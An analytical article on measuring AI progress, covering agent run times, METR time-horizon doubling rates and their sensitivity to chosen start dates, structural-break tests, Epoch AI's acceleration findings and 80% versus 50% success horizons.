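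Jellyfish measures turns in whole minutes and adds one to the difference between start and end, so no turn can be shorter than one minute. Its median of one minute therefore means that at least half of all turns began and ended within the same clock minute, and it could not show a change from 45 seconds to 30. Its figures for the longest turns include time when the agent was idle.

Some of those gaps are long. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another repeated a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything. Both would count as long periods without human involvement, though neither required the agent to do much.

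Most long runs may be more useful than these. Turns above Jellyfish's 99.9th percentile averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes), compared with 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive, but they probably produce fewer commits per minute. Each long turn produces about 20 times as many commits on average but lasts at least 94 minutes, while most of the short ones last about a minute.

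Jellyfish also says that new models such as Opus 4.7 are increasing how long agents can run. In its chart, the 99.9th percentile run time for Opus 4.7 starts low in mid-March, spikes above 150 minutes among early adopters and settles near 90 minutes by late April, which is within the range of Opus 4.6. The claim therefore depends on the period of the spike, when the model probably had few users, who may have been unusually ambitious.

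### Use, autonomy and capability

Anthropic's figure is good evidence about how people used Claude Code. In the last months of 2025, a small share of interactive turns became considerably longer, and random error can't easily explain the change. It is less clear how many people were responsible, because the percentile is calculated over turns rather than users.

The 99.9th percentile is more ambiguous as evidence about autonomy. A 45-minute turn means that nobody gave a new instruction for 45 minutes, unless waits for permission inflate the figure. But Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since faster models and subagents (helper agents that work in parallel) let Claude do more in less time. Anthropic's internal data are more direct evidence. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4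 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Those results cover one unusual group of users, and Claude judged which tasks were hard and which attempts succeeded.

A long run time is weak evidence of capability, partly because failure can also prolong a run. In the Copilot data, 9.1% of turns involved repeated tool failures and retries, and a typical one took 36 model calls, compared with 4.5 for the median turn. Run time also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Building to the Test* (2026), runs with Claude lasted about 17 to 27 minutes when the agent had no automated check for its work, and 65 to 221 minutes when it could use one and try again.

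Anthropic nevertheless uses the run times in an argument about capability. It contrasts the run time of roughly 42 minutes with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and adds in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across them. But in the main text it concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle.

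The gap between the two numbers doesn't support that conclusion by itself. METR's five hours is human working time, and an agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The longest turns in Claude Code could already involve tasks as long as those in METR's estimate. People may still be giving Claude less latitude than it could use, but the internal record of rising success with fewer interventions is better evidence for this.

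The stable median is no better as a measure of capability, because tasks can become more valuable while the typical turn still takes 45 seconds. In its June study, Anthropic estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The prices are coarse estimates by a model, and the period ends about two months after the published run times do.

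## How the start and end dates set the measured rate

Six extra weeks of data more than halved the yearly growth factor for the longest Claude Code turns. That series covered only a few months, but a longer series can also be sensitive to its dates. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, and their growth rate depends heavily on the starting year.

### Three rates from one table

When METR introduced its larger task suite in January 2026, it listed doubling times for three periods. All three end at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the newest model in the table, and differ only in their start dates. The last two columns below project each rate two years forward from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

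| Models released since | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 | 302-fold | 1,610 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the three horizons are just under two weeks, just over six weeks and about 40 weeks. Someone deciding whether AI could take over a month-long project by late 2027 would get a different answer from the first row than from the other two.

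METR gives a 95% interval only for the middle rate. It is a doubling time of 107 to 161 days, or growth by a factor of 4.8 to 10.6 per year. Both of the other rates lie outside this interval, which is possible because METR calculates it by resampling tasks and runs with the start date fixed. The interval shows how much the rate might change with a different set of tasks, but not with a start date a year earlier or later.

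The first row also isn't quite the same series as the other two, because it includes METR's old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### Why a shorter period is more sensitive

The slope of a least-squares line is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is a model's release date, yᵢ the logarithm of its horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Each point counts in proportion to its distance from the average date, so the first and last models have the most influence. A shorter period usually has fewer models between them, and its dates are closer together, which makes the denominator smaller. An error in one point then changes the slope more.

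Suppose a new model comes out every six months and the horizon doubles each time. Two years of data then contain five models, and six years contain 13. If a lucky result doubles the newest model's measured horizon, the rate fitted to two years of data rises from 2 to 2.4 doublings a year, and the doubling time falls from 183 days to 152. With six years of data, the doubling time falls only to 177 days. An error of this size is realistic, since METR says the choice of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

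METR's January table lists 11 models that set a new record when they came out. At least two of them are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so the rate since 2024 is calculated from at most nine models.

The newest model is also usually the hardest to measure. In March 2026 that model was Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Few tasks in the suite were much longer than that, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR fitted the curve. In one test, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's results, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the best-fitting curve was steeper without the failures on short tasks.

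METR also tried leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a year earlier, that drop lengthens the doubling time from about 97 days to 122. Measured from the first GPT-4, nearly three years earlier, it lengthens it from about 138 days to 153. (Both comparisons use the January values for the older models.)

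A long period averages over years in which companies built and trained models differently, so its rate may describe neither the early years nor the recent ones. The spread in the table can't establish whether the pace really changed in 2024, which is a separate question from how sensitive each rate is to its start and end dates.

### Rates from two models

Many claims about progress use a doubling time calculated from only two models. The next table shows this calculation for pairs of models drawn from three in METR's January release. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, an updated version called GPT-4 1106 on 6 November 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. The last column uses the same models' horizons on METR's earlier task suite.

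| From | To | Days | Horizon, new suite | Doubling time, new suite | Doubling time, old suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 3.5 to 320 minutes | 151 days | 172 days |
| GPT-4 1106 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 749 | 3.6 to 320 minutes | 116 days | 147 days |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 1106 | 237 | 3.5 to 3.6 minutes | 16 years | 1 year |

Starting eight months later raises the yearly growth factor from 5.3 to 8.9. The horizon grows by almost the same multiple in both cases, because it hardly changed during the eight months left out.

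The 16-year doubling time is calculated correctly, but it is useless as an estimate. Rounding alone could move it anywhere from 8 years to infinity, and the 95% interval for each model's horizon runs from under 2 minutes to about 7 minutes. On the old suite, the same two models had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, which gives a doubling time of about a year. If the new suite's figures had existed in late 2023, someone could have used them to claim that progress had stopped, but two years later the horizon was 89 times as long.

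The slow stretch lasted into 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times in 560 days, or once every 93 days. METR's fitted doubling time since 2024 is 88.6 days, so that fit starts close to the end of the slow stretch.

Rates based on two models are cruder than fitted ones because they ignore every model in between. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the two-model doubling time is 151 days, while METR's fit to models since 2023 gives 131 days. A straight line between the two endpoints would put GPT-4 1106 at about 10 minutes instead of 3.6, and including that low early point makes the fitted line steeper.

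Later corrections can also change the endpoints. Until 3 March 2026, METR's method included a penalty that made the fitted success curves too shallow. METR found that this had raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and the GPT-4 values stayed the same, the doubling times of 151 and 116 days would become 159 and 122. The correction therefore affects the doubling time less than the choice between two versions of GPT-4 does.

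### The effect of new tasks

The new suite changed the measured rate even when the dates stayed the same. For models since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The models themselves had not changed, but the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper.

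METR had increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend. Part of the change could also come from the models, since METR re-tested only some of them. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5, but the three oldest models used to calculate it kept their old values.

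The long tasks matter most for recent models, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so even an estimate in that range could put a two-hour task at eight hours. The longest estimates are also more likely to be too high, because an error can place a shorter task among the longest.

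An error of that kind changes the slope, unlike one that multiplies every task length by the same factor. It raises the newest models' horizons but barely affects GPT-4's, because GPT-4 failed most of the long tasks. When METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%. That is a modest change over the whole series, but recent models have the most influence on a rate measured over a short period.

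### The rates people quote

METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months became the standard figure in news reports. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) used it in July 2025, when it was METR's main published result. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) still used it in late February 2026, about a month after the new table came out.

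A doubling time of seven months was still correct for the whole period since 2019. But Coast FM wrote in the present tense that AI "is getting" twice as good every seven months, when METR's doubling time for recent models was less than half that. So although the article was about how alarmingly fast AI was developing, it understated the current pace.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, whose full title ends "Now 10x/Year", compares growth of about 10x a year with about 3x before 2024. The 10x comes from a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is halfway between two trends in a footnote: 3 months for models from 2025 alone and 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025. The 3-month trend would give 16x a year and the 4-month trend 8x, so the 10x figure does not come from fitting either period.

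The footnote's labels also differ from METR's table. METR's doubling time is 2.9 months since 2024 and 4.3 months since 2023, so each of the post's trends is close to the METR rate for a period starting a year earlier. The post may have used a different selection of models. It acknowledges that the speed-up could be an artifact of METR's tasks and says that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

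Some later reports misstated METR's original estimate, which was a doubling every seven months. In articles on the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, both Newsroom America and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, said the original chart had shown a doubling every four months. Faisal, citing The Information, puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months, so a reader would conclude that the pace had hardly changed since the first chart.

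A doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly 10x a year. This is between METR's January rates for models since 2023 and since 2024, but Faisal doesn't specify a period in the sentence containing the figure. Because the suite is new and there is no start date, it isn't clear whether growth has slowed or sped up since January.

### Forecasts from a long period

The longest period can mislead too. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours and put a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours.

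Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, with METR's interval running from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but warned against taking the number literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, was more cautious and thought the apparent acceleration of recent months could be real or a statistical artifact. The lower end of the interval is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the result by itself was compatible with almost no progress.

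METR's tests soon reached their limit. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Any rate calculated up to that model would have depended on a value that the tests couldn't measure reliably.

The November update allows a rough check of all three January rates. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at those rates gives horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours for early September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Faisal reports that recent models including Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the estimate from the shortest period was closest, and the estimate from the longest was too low by almost a factor of three.

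This is only one comparison, and METR changed its tasks in between. Still, a forecaster who always chose the longest series for its stability would have done badly in 2026. The rate since 2024 was based on less data but was more useful for this forecast.

### A flat period at OpenAI

A short period can also make progress seem to stop. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often its agents succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths. The technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart as flat, while METR's chart and similar ones suggested rapid growth.

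The data matter because they come from ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by software, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or depend on things the agent hasn't seen. If agents improve on tasks like METR's but not on requests like these, a benchmark trend is a poor guide to how much agents help with research.

Over the six months from January to July, METR's three January rates would multiply a horizon by 1.9, 2.6 and 4.1. A flat result is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's agents weren't improving at the fastest of these rates on the work they were given, if that work stayed similar. It is weaker evidence against the slowest rate, because an increase of less than one doubling could be hard to see in noisy monthly data. It is also a poor guide to the following six months, since METR's series was flat for eight months in 2023, shortly before its fastest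 growth.

According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If staff delegated harder tasks of the same length, success rates could stay level while the agents got better. The report also gives OpenAI's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and doesn't depend on what staff delegate. In OpenAI's internal version, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's own estimate since late 2024. The periods and versions differ, so this is weak evidence that progress sped up, but it gives no sign that progress stopped.

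OpenAI's next set of figures, in November, covered a later period, from March to October. OpenAI estimates that over those months agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original rate.

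The flat months were not the start of a lasting plateau, but Naam may still have read the first chart correctly. Most of the improvement may have come after July, and OpenAI revised its method between the two reports. The new figures also compare only two months, so an unusually bad March would exaggerate the rise.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam responds to the new data with the narrower claim that, at an 80% success rate, the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is compatible with the large gains OpenAI reports, because a stricter threshold can follow a different trend. However, Naam's comparison covers only four months and leaves out March to May, which OpenAI's includes. At METR's January rates, task length would grow by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.6 in four months,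 so one or two unusual months could account for much of a shortfall.

Naam's evidence about the current level is stronger. After adjusting for vague requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high, respectively, and a choice of dates can't explain gaps that large. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites one of Naam's charts against a critic who had inferred short timelines from METR's trend and similar ones. The gap in level is a good reason to doubt that benchmark horizons describe everyday research, but it doesn't show how fast the agents are improving at that research.

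## Telling a real change of pace from a chosen start date

METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half its doubling time since 2019. Someone who quotes only the recent figure may have picked an unusually steep stretch, or may be right because the pace really changed. Statisticians call such a change a structural break. People can easily see one in noisy data where none exists, especially when they choose the break date by looking at the chart.

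### Testing for a break at an unknown date

Suppose an analyst picks a date before seeing the data, fits one growth rate before that date and another after it, and calculates a statistic for how much better two rates fit than one. If the true rate never changed, the statistic will exceed 3.84, the usual critical value for a change in one parameter, only 5% of the time in a large sample.

The 3.84 cutoff no longer works if the analyst finds the date by searching the data. Noise makes some dates look more like a break than others, and picking the one that looks most like a break amounts to running many tests and reporting the most favourable result. An analyst who searches the middle 70% of a long series and still uses 3.84 will find a "break" about 40% of the time when the rate is constant.

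The econometrician Donald Andrews published the standard remedy in 1993. The analyst calculates the statistic at every candidate date, takes the largest value and compares it with a threshold raised to account for the search. The search leaves out dates near the beginning and end of the series, where one of the two rates would be estimated from very few points.

Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives a 5% critical value of 8.68 for one parameter when the search for a break date leaves out 15% of the data at each end. Leaving out only 10% at each end adds dates to the search and raises the critical value to 9.11. If the analyst tests only the midpoint, the critical value is 3.79, close to the usual 3.84.

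Andrews's values are slightly too low, partly because he simulated a continuous process in discrete steps, which can miss its highest points. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated them without simulation and got 8.86 and 9.32. With either set, the test statistic must be more than twice as large to detect a break at an unknown date as to detect one at a date fixed in advance.

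### The claimed pause in global warming

Climate researchers argued for a long time about this problem. Global surface temperatures rose slowly for some years after 1998, and many papers discussed the causes of a "pause" or "slowdown" without testing whether the trend had changed. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, examined one version of the slowdown claim, which compares 2001–2014 with 1972–2000. In HadCRUT4, one of the main temperature records, the warming rate fell from 0.0172°C a year in the first period to 0.0030°C a year in the second.

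Under the old trend, a 14-year period picked at random would have had less than a 2% chance of showing such slow warming. But people had singled out this period because its rate was low. Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 artificial temperature series in which the old trend and the old amount of random variation continued to 2014, and found that 31% contained at least one 14-year stretch with warming as slow as the real one. The figure was 73% for NASA's record, which fills in some missing data from the fast-warming Arctic.

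Many charts of the pause also drew two separate trend lines that did not meet in 2001, as if the temperature had jumped that year. The second line adds two parameters, its slope and its level, so the model fits better by chance. A test that allowed for both gave a p-value of 0.06 for the HadCRUT4 temperature record, even before correcting for the choice of date. When Rahmstorf and colleagues required the lines to meet, none of five temperature records showed a change in trend with even 80% confidence.

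They applied the same standard to claims of faster warming. The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a heat record in most data sets, but a search for trend changes found none after 1980. They noted that later data might still show that warming had accelerated around 2014. When a test finds no change, the data are compatible with a constant rate, but a real change can be too small or too recent to detect.

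### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score mentioned earlier. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new high score between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date. It tried 5,000 dates, and the best fit was 8 April 2024. Before that date, the index rose by 8.3 points a year. Afterwards it rose by 15.5 points a year, an 85% faster rate, which Epoch AI rounds to 90% in the headline.

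To check the result, Epoch AI then compared the two lines with a single line on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise additional parameters. The two lines scored better on both. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 random resamples of the 17 points, the two lines scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. Leaving out the models from before 2023, whose scores are less certain, did not substantially change the conclusions.

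These checks are less strict than Andrews's test. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, and the model with a break has two more parameters than the single line, so AIC favours a break whenever the test statistic is above 4. For 17 points, the BIC threshold is 5.7. Resampling doesn't correct for the search either, because a bend that arose by chance in the original data will also appear in most of the resamples.

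The published AIC values are enough to work out the statistic. AIC is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. The single line has two parameters and an AIC of 48.8, so −2 ln L is 44.8. The model with a break has four parameters and an AIC of 43.6, so −2 ln L is 35.6. The statistic is the difference, 9.2.

If Epoch AI had fixed the date in advance, chance alone would produce a value of 9.2 about once in 400 tests. But it searched the middle 80% of the period, for which the 5% critical value is 9.11 according to Andrews and 9.32 according to Anatolyev and Kosenok. The evidence is therefore on the borderline of significance. (The comparison is rough, because these critical values assume a large sample without a trend, and Epoch AI had 17 points on a rising line.)

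The size of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the later rate runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Rates calculated from pairs of models in its table show similar uncertainty. The index rose by 10 points a year from Gopher, a Google DeepMind model of December 2021, to GPT-4o in May 2024. It rose by 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5, which came only three months after Gopher, to GPT-4o. From GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it rose by 17 points a year. Progress was faster after May 2024 with either starting model, but by a factor of 1.7 with Gopher and 3.8 with GPT-3.5.

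### Reasoning models as a reason to expect a break

The case for a break is stronger if there is a reason to expect one at about that date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training favours those that reach a correct answer. If an analyst takes the break date from OpenAI's release announcement instead of the chart, 3.84 is closer to the right threshold.

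Still, a lot happened in AI in 2023 and 2024, and if the line had bent six months earlier, people would have found another event to explain it. The explanation deserves more weight if it also predicts something other than the bend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to a test of this kind. It covers the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each measure's data, from a single straight line to a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, and judged them mainly by their errors over the following six months. It then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process.

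On the first three measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It had already cautioned in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

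In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If the new training method caused the acceleration, models without it should have continued at roughly the old pace, and they did. However, companies may have put less effort into those models once reasoning models were doing better, which would also lower their rate.

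A jump in September 2024 could also explain why the fitted break came in April. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so the best fit may start the steeper line some months before it. The 90% interval for the break date, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before the first reasoning model came out.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change. But the three measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

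### Agreement with METR and the choice of scale

Epoch AI also found a break in METR's time horizons, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. This is some further evidence that the change of pace is real, since METR uses different tasks and measures how long people take to do them. But the two series are not independent, because they mostly measure the same models. If OpenAI had released o1 six months later, both breaks would have come later. Both series also give a lot of weight to programming, so a speed-up confined to programming would show up in both and could look like a general one.

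The two series could also share a measurement problem, because equal gains in a benchmark score need not be equal gains in ability. Suppose a model's ability improves by the same amount every year and its chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve. Its scores in seven successive years might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The first four scores alone would look like an acceleration, and the last four like a slowdown.

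Epoch AI and METR avoid this simple version of the problem by estimating an underlying ability from scores. In the mathematics index, for instance, the chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The correction depends on the assumed curve being right for every question. If harder tests separate models more sharply than the fitted curve allows, steady progress will appear to speed up when models reach those tests.

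Long tasks may well behave this way. If a model has to get ten steps right in a row, improving from 90% to 95% on each step raises its success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. METR's suite has 66 very short tasks and 162 longer ones, and METR fits a single curve to each model's results on both. As models master the short tasks, more of their measured progress has to come from the long ones, which could steepen the trend.

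As described earlier, Fithian found that tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes barely get harder for AI as they get longer, which points to a similar effect. On METR's older task suite, the longest horizon was under 9 minutes at the start of 2024 and reached 39 minutes with o1 in December. Models therefore crossed much of this range in the year of the supposed acceleration.

The easy range can't be the whole explanation, though, because growth should then have slowed back down once models had left it. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on the same suite rose from 39 minutes to 289 in 342 days, a doubling every 119 days, which is still much faster than METR's rate since 2019.

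### Curves that fit the past equally well

Even if progress did speed up in 2024, it may since have continued at a steady faster rate, kept accelerating or begun to level off. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that reanalyses METR's results, fits four such trajectories to the January 2026 data. All four fit almost equally well but give very different forecasts. The table gives the average forecast date for two 50% time horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

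| Curve | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic, steadily accelerating | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
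| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Using a quadratic instead of a constant doubling time shifts the shorter forecast by ten months and the longer one by about two and a half years. Each interval covers only the uncertainty within its own curve, so a forecaster who presents just one row will seem more certain than the data justify.

A METR researcher replied that several of the curves would probably fit the full series, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, less well. The post's author then added METR's older results and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well. The older results also added a visible kink that a single smooth curve doesn't fit well. The author didn't try a line with a break, so the post doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result. A bend in 2024 could be real without helping much to decide which row of the table to believe.

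### Later results

A rate published before new results arrive can be tested on them without correcting for a search over start dates. METR published the three growth rates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) in January 2026. Applied to Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon from November 2025, they give the following projections for the end of March 2026.

| Rate fitted to models since | Doubling time | Projected horizon |
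|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 8 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 10 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 14 hours |

METR then reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The projection from the 2024 rate came closest, but the one from the 2023 rate is also inside the interval. The projection from the 2019 rate, 8.4 hours before rounding, is just below it. The result therefore favours a faster recent pace but doesn't distinguish the 2023 rate from the 2024 one.

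A weakness of this test is that it depends on the starting value, Opus 4.5's estimated horizon. If METR's later correction cut that estimate by the full 20%, the slowest projection would fall to under 7 hours and the fastest to under 12, which would put Mythos Preview even further ahead of the 2019 rate. But the uncertainty about Opus 4.5 was much larger than 20%. If its true horizon was twice the estimate, which METR's interval allows, the projection at the 2019 rate would be almost 17 hours, which fits the Mythos result well.

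The result for Mythos Preview is also near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR estimates that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. A 30% cut would bring 16 hours down to about 11.

Such details made a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026. Extrapolating to that date gives a time horizon of about 7 hours at the slowest rate and 9 hours at the fastest. METR's main estimate was 12 hours, above both, but its estimate without the public tasks almost matched the 7-hour projection.

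None of this establishes that the pace changed in 2024. If progress had sped up gradually since 2019, the long-run rate would also have been too slow to match progress in 2026. One or two models are also a small sample, and either could have been unusually good.

Results from later in 2026 strengthen the case for a faster pace, but they look more like a steady faster rate than continued acceleration. METR's November update was closest to the projection from the 2024 rate. Epoch AI now gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, slightly below the 15.5 it had fitted to data up to December 2025, though the two estimates have different start dates.

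Globaia, which publishes visual explainers, reports a further speed-up. It says METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index and is higher than the company's published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Those models are at the end of the series, where a few results have the most influence on the slope, and outsiders cannot test them. Globaia says METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

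## How success thresholds, repeated attempts and test setups change a trend

Nearly all the growth rates in the last two sections are for METR's 50% horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The 80% horizon is much shorter and has grown more slowly in recent data.

### The 80% horizon

With base-2 logarithms, the METR success curve described earlier is

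success rate = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t))

where h is the 50% horizon, t the human time and β the steepness. The logistic function σ(x) equals 0.8 when x = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.386. Setting β(log2 h − log2 t) equal to 1.386 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

(METR uses natural logarithms, which makes its β about 1.44 times as large but leaves both horizons unchanged.)

The ratio of the two horizons therefore depends only on β. The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon when β is 0.6, and an eleventh when β is 0.4, because the curve is flatter.

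Taking logarithms of both sides shows what happens to a trend:

log2(80% horizon) = log2 h − 1.386/β

If β is the same for every model, the last term is constant and the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. The 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon if newer models have flatter curves, and faster if they have steeper ones.

In the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons, and both grew at about the same pace. The gap has since widened. On the original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, almost 11 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

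Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Between these two models, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every four months (about 8x a year), while the 80% horizon doubled roughly every ten and a half months (about 2.2x a year).

One reader of the forum post *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% trend had returned to its earlier, slower slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon caused a stir, had an 80% horizon almost exactly on the straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. Models may have improved at long tasks without becoming equally dependable on shorter ones, or, as a further comment suggested, noise may have inflated the recent 50% estimates.

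METR's analysis gives some support to the noise explanation. Failures on very easy tasks inflate the 50% horizon but lower the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by a quarter, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

Errors in the human times also widen the gap between the two horizons for the strongest models. A rough correction gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes. That reduces the ratio between them from about 10 to 6, close to the 2025 value.

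METR also tried giving every model the same β. Of all the methods it compared, this one best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, so much of the variation in β between models may be noise. A shared β also makes the 50% horizon 5.2 times the 80% horizon for every model, so the two trends must be parallel. An analyst could make the slowdown at 80% disappear by choosing this method.

The 80% horizon is a poor independent check on the 50% horizon. METR warns that a two-parameter curve can't fit high and low success rates separately. If a model improves on tasks it used to complete only 20% of the time, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

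Even the level of the 80% horizon is uncertain. In a discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a METR researcher put Opus 4.5's horizon at 42 minutes on the newer task suite, up from 27 minutes on the old one. The post's model gives about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but about 5 minutes for a random task of that length, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR's researchers doubted the 5-minute figure, and one had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's.

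These differences also affect forecasts. Assuming a constant doubling time, the post forecasts a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2028. At 80% success, the date moves to February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and October 2030 for randomly picked tasks.

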